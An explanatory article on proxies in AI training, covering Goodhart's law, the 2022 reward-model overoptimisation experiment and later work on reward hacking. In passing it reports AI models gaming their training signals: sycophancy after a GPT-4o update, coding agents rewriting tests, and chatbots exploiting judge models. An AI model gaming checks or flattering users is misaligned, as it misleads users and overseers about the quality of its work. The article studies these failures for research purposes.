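# Benchmark scores and user approval as standards of correctness in AI, and what happens when models are optimised for them

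## What counts as a correct answer, and how scores and ratings stand in for it

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want true answers, working code and sound advice. They can rarely measure these directly, and certainly not millions of times during training. But they can measure how many questions a model gets right on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), which of two answers a user prefers, or whether a program passes automatic tests. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, which is whatever the developers or users want from the model.

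Proxies work well enough that nobody could build a modern chatbot without them. A model that gets 90% on a school mathematics test is almost certainly better at school mathematics than one that gets 40%. But when developers train models to raise a proxy score, or keep only the models that score highest, the score can keep rising while the accuracy of the answers stalls or even falls.

### Criterion and evidence

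Seventeen times 24 is 408, even if every user of a chatbot gives that answer a thumbs-down. Arithmetic supplies the criterion, meaning what makes the answer correct, and the users' opinion is at best evidence that it is correct. For a joke, the audience's approval is part of the criterion, because a joke succeeds partly by making people laugh. Laughter isn't the whole criterion, since people also laugh at bad jokes when their boss tells them.

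Medical advice is much closer to the sum than to the joke, because whether it is correct depends mostly on facts rather than on people's opinions of it. Whether a coughing infant needs a doctor tonight depends on the infant's lungs, not on how the parent rates the reply. Patients' opinions do help determine, to a small degree, whether advice is good, because advice that nobody understands or follows does no good.

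In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians graded the model's answers and found 44% of them low in accuracy. Lay readers rated these poor answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' own, and were about as ready to act on them. They correctly guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written a reply roughly half the time. The evidence has limits, because the doctors' answers were short forum replies rather than their best work, and the study is old by the standards of the field. Readers did respond to quality, since they rated the model's accurate answers above the doctors'.

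Newer work also finds that ratings only loosely track accuracy. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever, ten of them accurate and five inaccurate. Participants trusted the inaccurate replies about two points less on a seven-point scale, and age, health literacy and experience with chatbots made no detectable difference. But depending on the reply, 11% to 36% of participants agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate. For chest pain, and for a headache with disturbed vision, fewer than half disagreed with the inaccurate advice. The researchers labelled the replies themselves, without a clinician, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

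Part of the looseness comes from what goes into a rating. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 caregivers what they valued in a chatbot's advice on childhood infections, and accuracy and credibility came out on top. Then the caregivers rated actual replies, and usefulness turned out to drive their overall satisfaction most: each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by about 2.5. "Accuracy" in that survey could only mean perceived correctness, because the researchers had dropped every quality that takes medical training to judge. Training may not cure the problem either. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated 100 responses to real clinical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited. (The study did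 not measure whether the clinical advice itself was right.)

A benchmark score is evidence too, even when the marking of every question is indisputable. The marking settles whether the model got those questions right, but people use the total to judge how it will answer their own questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score shows low error on that distribution but cannot show how the model will do once the distribution shifts. A benchmark can therefore mislead either by accepting wrong answers or by asking unrepresentative questions.

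### Where a proxy enters

Ratings affect a model most directly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly. The training signal is therefore a prediction of people's preferences, which are themselves only evidence of quality. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers also assume users will later want what paid labellers like in a controlled setting.

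*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the gaps between reward and correctness that other training signals leave. A developer can replace the human raters with an AI judge, which is cheaper, but the judge has its own blind spots and the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. The developer can also use an automatic check, such as a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the expected one) or a comparison of the final number in a mathematics problem with the known answer. Such checks come much closer to measuring correctness, but they are narrow. If the checker looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess with invented working earns the same reward as a careful derivation.

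Companies also use proxies to choose which model to release. A company trains many versions, runs each through internal evaluations, and may put the best candidates through an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users react to different versions. Keeping the top scorer out of fifty versions is a form of optimisation for the score, even though the selection doesn't change any model's parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as adaptive overfitting, in which repeated testing and tuning leak information about the benchmark into development decisions even though no test answers reached the training data.

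Public rankings order models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Customers and journalists read them, so companies have reason to want a high score for its own sake. *Why machines will still not rule the world* lists three ways this can weaken the link between score and ability: models train on public data that includes the test items, developers report results selectively, or they tune their models to the raters' tastes. Rankings also affect the other two uses of scores, selection and training. A company that wants to climb a leaderboard will choose release candidates that do well on it, and will soon train for it too. The strength of this push towards higher scores, whether through training or selection, is called optimisation pressure.

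### Scores from comparisons, and the training objective

Reward models and vote-based rankings both have to turn a pile of "A beat B" judgements into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets it out, every item has a positive latent strength $p$, and a judge prefers A to B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

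$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the judge prefers A. A lead of one point makes it 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. To fit a reward model, the developer adjusts it until the choices that the raters really made come out as probable as possible.

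Adding ten to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, because only differences between scores appear in the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device, because its zero is arbitrary for each prompt and its scores for answers unlike those the raters saw are extrapolations. No score therefore marks the line between right and wrong. If two answers are both false, the reward model will still rank one above the other, and training will still favour the higher-ranked one.

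The formula also treats disagreement with the scores as noise. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour, refined this by assuming that raters make errors at a constant rate, no matter how much better one clip is than the other. This accounts for occasional mistakes, but not for a bias that the raters share. If most of them prefer longer or more confident answers, the fitted score rises with length and confidence, and the formula provides no way to tell this preference from a preference for truth.

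Once the reward model exists, training maximises its score with a brake attached. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers is from the starting model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that the starting model would seldom have given. The number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

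For a fixed reward, the best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. If one answer scores two points more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 485 million when $\beta=0.1$. At the lower value, even a small error in the scores can largely determine which answer the model gives.

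The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model had data. It does not depend on whether those answers are true, so a move towards accurate answers is penalised as much as an equally large move towards flattering ones. If the model still moves too far, the result is overoptimisation, which Lambert distinguishes from ordinary overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the model gets better at the proxy, even on new prompts, while its performance on the actual goal stops improving and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traced that rise and fall by experiment.

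### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is usually attributed to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* dealt with audits of British universities. Lambert instead credits Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability a year earlier. The later wording is more sweeping than Goodhart's, because it sounds as if every measure fails as soon as it becomes a target, while he described only a tendency.

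Neither sentence explains why the pattern collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each mechanism with a basketball example.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest person in town is probably not the best player. If ability and luck vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, a model version that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. It is still a better bet than a version that scores eight points above average. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four kinds and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy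 is imperfect.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal within the ordinary range but not outside it. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A reward model can fail in the same way when training leads the chatbot to give answers unlike any that the raters compared.

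*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example when he wrote his post, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later gave a hypothetical one. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, a reward model may learn to score length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

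*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In a story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In AI, the second party may be a company that wants a place on a leaderboard, or the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that its curves might not hold for stronger models. By 2026, Wang and colleagues' catalogue of such behaviour included coding agents rewriting tests.

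The damage from optimising a proxy depends partly on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error, and finds that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates, where a higher score is a sign of a worse candidate. This qualifies Garrabrant's verdict that noise is the benign case, because whether it is benign depends on how rare very large errors are, and a developer who has looked only at typical answers may not know that.

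The four names can also lead people to diagnose a problem too quickly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, treats the categories as candidate explanations that each require their own evidence. If a chatbot's answers get longer and its reward rises while its accuracy drops, the reward model may have learned to reward length itself, or training may have produced answers longer than any the raters saw. Both would produce the same symptoms, and only an experiment that varies length separately could distinguish them.

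### Is it wrong to replace a value with a metric?

Much writing on metrics assumes that replacing a value with a metric is itself the fault. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simple metric replaces a rich value and distorts it. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but objects that "it is not entirely clear what the problem is". Every proxy leaves things out, by definition, and people use proxies because the full value is often too complicated to measure and they still have to make decisions. So distortion alone can't be the harm, and Neth asks under what conditions maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

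His answer uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the world has several good features and limited resources to devote to them. True value depends on all the features and the proxy on only some. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its minimum, because if one were still above its minimum, moving resources from it to a measured feature would raise the proxy further.

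Whether this does any harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, true value is $x+y$, and resources limit them to $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The best attainable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a slight gain for one that began at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

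Neth turns the contrast into two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best attainable states keep at least one omitted feature above its minimum. This guarantees that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Neth adds that a crude proxy can still be the better choice. In the example, the proxy falls short of the ideal by about 2.4, so it is better to use the proxy if finding and pursuing the true value would lose more than 2.4.

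For chatbots, this means that the usual diagnosis, that developers substituted approval for truth, explains little by itself. Training on approval may greatly improve an early chatbot that rambles and ignores the question, even if no rater ever checks a fact. But if a chatbot's answers are already mostly accurate, further training on the same signal can make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. This happened to OpenAI's GPT-4o after an update in April 2025. Explaining such a case requires knowing which quality the proxy left out, how much of that quality the model already had, and how strongly the developer optimised for the proxy.

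The model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes a fixed stock of resources, so that beyond some point more of the measured quality must mean less of the unmeasured. In AI, more data or computing power can raise approval and accuracy together, and the theorem does not cover growing resources. Its results also concern only the long run and give no estimate of how soon the decline sets in. Neth acknowledges this second limit and draws the fairly modest practical lesson that proxies may be fine if nobody optimises them too hard. He also defends people who change a test after a machine has passed it, which critics call moving the goalposts. A benchmark is a proxy for ability, so replacing it is reasonable when a system passes without having the ability.

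Neth thinks the most plausible remedy is to stop optimising a proxy once true value starts to fall, and then look for a better one. This requires noticing the fall, which he concedes is hard when the thing that matters is hard to measure. Garrabrant suggests using a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's, so that developers can optimise one and check the result with the other, as they do when they hold back some data for testing. Independence is hard to achieve. For example, a second panel of raters with the same preference for long, confident answers would approve the same mistakes.

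## A reward model pushed too far: the overoptimisation experiment of 2022

To stop training before true quality falls, a developer needs a way to measure it. Researchers had often seen a reward rise while the answers got worse, but human comparisons were so expensive that nobody had measured the effect carefully. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set up an experiment in which they could measure true quality at every step. Later studies still compare their results with the curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the paper that reported the experiment.

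### A model in place of the raters

Doing this with people would take an enormous number of comparisons, because the differences are small and each training run has to be measured many times. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They defined this model's score as the true quality of an answer and called it the gold reward model.

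The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy learns the gold model's standard only from a limited number of comparisons, just as a company's reward model learns the standard of its human raters.

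Gao and colleagues then optimised a chatbot, in most runs a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time. The gold model scored the same answers, but its scores played no part in the optimisation. The researchers set the starting model's average score to zero on every scale, so a positive gold score means the answers are better than the starting model's, and a negative score means they are worse.

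The experiment optimised the chatbot's answers for the proxy score in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's parameters to raise the score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to each prompt from the unchanged chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score.

### The fitted curves

To put different amounts of pressure on one axis, the experiment uses the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n nobody has to estimate it. Rank all the answers the model might give to a prompt by proxy score, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws lands at $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

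$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 100 answers is therefore about 3.6 nats from the starting model (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), and the best of 60,000 is about 10 nats away. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound, so the distance is smaller than the formula gives when a model often gives the same answer.

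With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $R$ for the gold score, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and on the method. In both, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, to take round numbers, the peak comes at a KL of 4, or roughly the best of 150 answers, and it would take the best of some 24 million to cancel the whole gain. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues admit this. They tried forms without the defect and found that these predicted worse.

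A curve with two free parameters can fit many sets of results, so it matters that the researchers also tested this one on results they had not yet seen. They chose the parabola after seeing best-of-n results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the gold scores matched the parabola's predictions. The proxy scores kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$, but no simple formula fitted them well.

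Larger proxies did better. Both $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But under reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fit every size, so a larger proxy differed only in having a smaller $b$, which made its curve bend less.

More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's choice when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training a proxy four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold score, while training it on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

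Overoptimisation was similar in the two sizes of chatbot tested. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. It would be reassuring if this held generally, because stronger models would then not exploit a given reward model any more than weaker ones. But the review *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the result rests on only two sizes, and cites evidence from other settings that more capable agents often reach higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable ones.

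The KL penalty, a usual precaution against overoptimisation, raised the proxy score at a given KL in this experiment but left the gold score at that KL unchanged, so it did no more than stopping earlier would have done. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings. Another usual precaution is to collect fresh comparisons partway through and train a new reward model on them. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, which removes some of the bend in the curve and leaves the $a$ term unchanged. This result comes from algebra on the fitted curve, not from an experiment. Wang and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which the model and evaluator adapt to each other over the rounds and end up with the same blind spots.

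KL was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, and for the same deterioration. Plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A limit such as "no more than 10 nats" therefore means little unless one also states the optimisation method.

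### What ordinary noise can and cannot do

Regressional Goodhart, in which selecting strongly for a high proxy score also selects for errors that inflate it, explains why the gold score lags behind the proxy score but not why the gold score falls.

Suppose each answer has a true quality and an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The proxy score is their sum, and the answer with the highest score out of 100 is selected. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and the proxy score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the winning score averages about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the selected answer's expected true quality is about 1.77. Selecting by true quality would give an average of 2.51.

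The noise wastes nearly a third of the possible gain. But 1.77 is still far better than the zero expected from a random answer, and choosing from 1,000 answers would do better still. The noisy judge needs about 3,000 answers to match what a perfect judge gets from 100. The same calculation applies to a company that releases the best-scoring of its private model variants.

Gao and colleagues prove that expected quality always rises with the proxy score if quality is normally distributed and the proxy's error is independent of quality and either normally distributed or confined to a very narrow range. In their experiment, the gold scores, which stand for quality, eventually fell as the proxy score rose, so at least one of these assumptions must be false for a real reward model.

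With a different kind of error, true quality can fall as the sample grows. Suppose the proxy measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand triggers a fault that adds 100 points to its score. The fault seldom appears in a small sample but usually appears in a sample of 1,000. When it does appear, a faulty answer wins regardless of its quality. The table gives the winner's expected true quality in each case.

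| Answers drawn | KL (nats) | Selecting on quality itself | Proxy with normal noise | Proxy with a rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | 3.54 | 2.51 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

At 10 or 100 draws the faulty proxy is the better of the two, so anyone who tested both at that level would choose it. It recovers at 10,000 because by then there are about ten faulty answers and the proxy ranks the best of them first. It wouldn't recover if a still rarer fault added 10,000 points and an even rarer one added a million.

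### Heavy tails, and errors that depend on quality

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the expected quality of answers above a score threshold falls back to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because almost every answer with a very high score has that score because of a very large error, and is otherwise a random draw from the starting model.

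The KL penalty does not protect against overoptimisation in this case. Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is about $1/x^3$ for large $x$. A chatbot that behaves exactly as before 99.99% of the time, and gives an answer that scores above 100,000 the other 0.01%, raises its average score by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0024 nats, so the penalty barely discourages this gross exploitation. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same rise of 10 points would require 50 nats, and the penalty would be prohibitive. Kwa and colleagues note that they show only that such a chatbot exists, not that training would find it, and a cap on the reward would rule it out.

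They also checked whether real reward models look like this. One reward model scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and each of two reward models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. The scores mostly looked normal, with one ambiguous case among the random strings. They then used a search method from jailbreak research to look for token strings with extremely high scores. Using the best string it found 1% of the time would have taken more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. The search couldn't cover every string, and both reward models were small open ones.

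If the error is light-tailed, the decline of 2022 needs another explanation. Another of their theorems shows that when light-tailed error is independent of quality, quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty loosens. They conclude that the error probably does depend on quality, and they use an example to show how little dependence is needed to limit quality. In the example, quality is standard normal. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. But almost all extreme scores belong to middling answers with large positive errors, so the average quality of the selected answers stays below 1 however strong the selection is.

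In a real reward model, the dependence probably arises from features of the text. A feature such as padding may raise the score and also make the answer worse, and sycophancy will begin to grow if it merely correlates with reward among the starting model's answers. Gao and colleagues give a compatible explanation. They attribute the bend, and hence $b$, mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and the shortfall in $a$ to ordinary noise. In an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reader objected that such effects needn't separate so neatly. The reply was that one part of the noise can be separated cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry". That seems right, so $a$ and $b$ are better read as describing a curve than as measuring two causes.

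If errors among the top-scoring answers decide the outcome, a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how hard one can optimise against it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how faithfully the proxy scores high-quality answers.

### A geometric account and a stopping rule

The decline also occurs outside language models. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it without relying on noise, using small simulated worlds such as grids that an agent walks across. They describe each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points the agent can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the reward of a behaviour is how far its point lies in that direction.

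A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. The reachable points fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). True reward is the horizontal coordinate, and the proxy reward increases in the direction (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees from the horizontal. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the slanting edge at (0.6, 0.8), where the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.6. It can still gain proxy reward by moving up along the edge, so it ends at the corner (0, 2), where the proxy reward is 1.6 and the true reward is zero.

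Until the path reaches a boundary, following the proxy always brings progress on the true goal if the angle between the two is below 90 degrees. Performance on the true goal can start to fall only when the path meets a boundary and turns. The boundary plays the same role as the fixed stock of resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Karwowski and colleagues drew many environments and pairs of true and proxy reward functions at random, producing about 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point as they optimised the proxy harder. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards and can't be carried over to chatbots, but it is evidence against the idea that optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true reward.

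The geometry also gives a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop as soon as the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triangle, that length is 1 and $\theta$ is 53°, so the threshold is 0.8. The first leg gains 1 per unit and movement along the edge gains only 0.45, so the rule stops training when it reaches the edge, which is the best point on the path.

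The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it is meant to prevent a drop in every possible true reward within the angle, so it also blocks changes that would have helped. In the triangle, if the true reward had been the vertical coordinate, which is only 37 degrees from the proxy, the slide would have raised it from 0.8 to 2, and the rule would still have forbidden it. The rule also needs an upper bound on the angle, and the guarantee fails if that bound is too low. For a chatbot, nobody has a good way to find the bound without already having a fair number of reliable judgements of true quality.

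### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that there is little room to avoid stopping rules by choosing a proxy that can't mislead. They call a proxy hackable if there are two behaviours that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

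Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that are equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot follows fixed plans, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because a higher-scoring plan never leaves fewer rooms clean than a lower-scoring one.

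The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic with a probability of 60% and otherwise does nothing, the proxy ranks this above always cleaning the kitchen, although cleaning the kitchen is worth more. Skalse and colleagues prove that once an agent may use any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant and so ranks all behaviours equally. This holds even among behaviours that already score well. Language models choose their words at random from a distribution, so the theorem applies to them.

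For a finite list of behaviours, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking. A company choosing among fifty finished models has such a list. But the proof builds the proxy from the true reward, which the company doesn't have.

Under the theorem's definition, a proxy is hackable if it puts even one pair of behaviours in the wrong order, including behaviours that no training run would ever come near. The paper itself says that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares this definition with a later one by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to what a developer worries about. The later definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward to begin with, and calls such a proxy hackable if the behaviour that maximises it does worse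 than the starting model. The 2022 curves meet the first definition as soon as the gold score turns down, but they meet the second only if the score ends below zero.

### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct alignment algorithms, even though these train a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. The reinforcement-learning formula, $d(a-b\log d)$, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is only one of the features responsible.

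The gap that the 2022 paper left was the effect of data, for which it found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The reasoning resembles the best-of-100 example. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average, so no training method can gain more than that from the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by about 41%. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget forgoes gains that the data would support, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

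Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of this law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. It still fitted well when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. The evidence for the square root in particular is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, and with noisy labels very slightly better. The researchers only reweighted or selected answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not test the law with human preferences or actual training.

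Much recent training replaces the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. A rubric is more explicit than a reward model, but the gold score still rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a chatbot trained on medical rubrics was tested on a different set of hard health questions. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the later steps, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The drop was larger in science, where the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These curves are plotted against training steps rather than KL, so they support the overall pattern of the 2022 result but don't test its formulas. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL for reward models that generate text, but cautions that the plot is not a fitted law.

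A better judge is only a partial remedy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a strong judge during training and then had three frontier models compare the trained chatbot with the original. They chose the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when judging without it. The chatbot had learned to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse at things the list omits, such as concision and factual precision. Judgments made without a rubric are also a proxy for quality, but the judges' quirks are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

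Judges can also misapply the criteria they have. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high mark for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that in school mathematics, where the right answers are known, model judges given no examples are easy to exploit when their verdicts are used as the reward.

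A model with a lower proxy score can be the better model, so relying on the proxy alone can lead someone to reject it. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tested a training method that gives less weight to proxy scores it has marked as unreliable. Compared with ordinary training, the proxy score fell from 0.564 to 0.549, while an independent judge's score rose from 0.271 to 0.317.

Lambert describes the pattern as familiar in practice, with the run looking healthy and the training reward climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. This rise and fall is about as well supported as anything in the field, but the exact formulas have much less evidence. The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the particular models and data, so readers can't use the 2022 paper to look up how far they can safely optimise against a reward model today.

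### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data. It does not measure the gap between those labels and what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation. If the gold model has picked up its human raters' biases, answers that appeal to those biases count as improvements. Real overoptimisation could therefore begin earlier than the gold curve shows.

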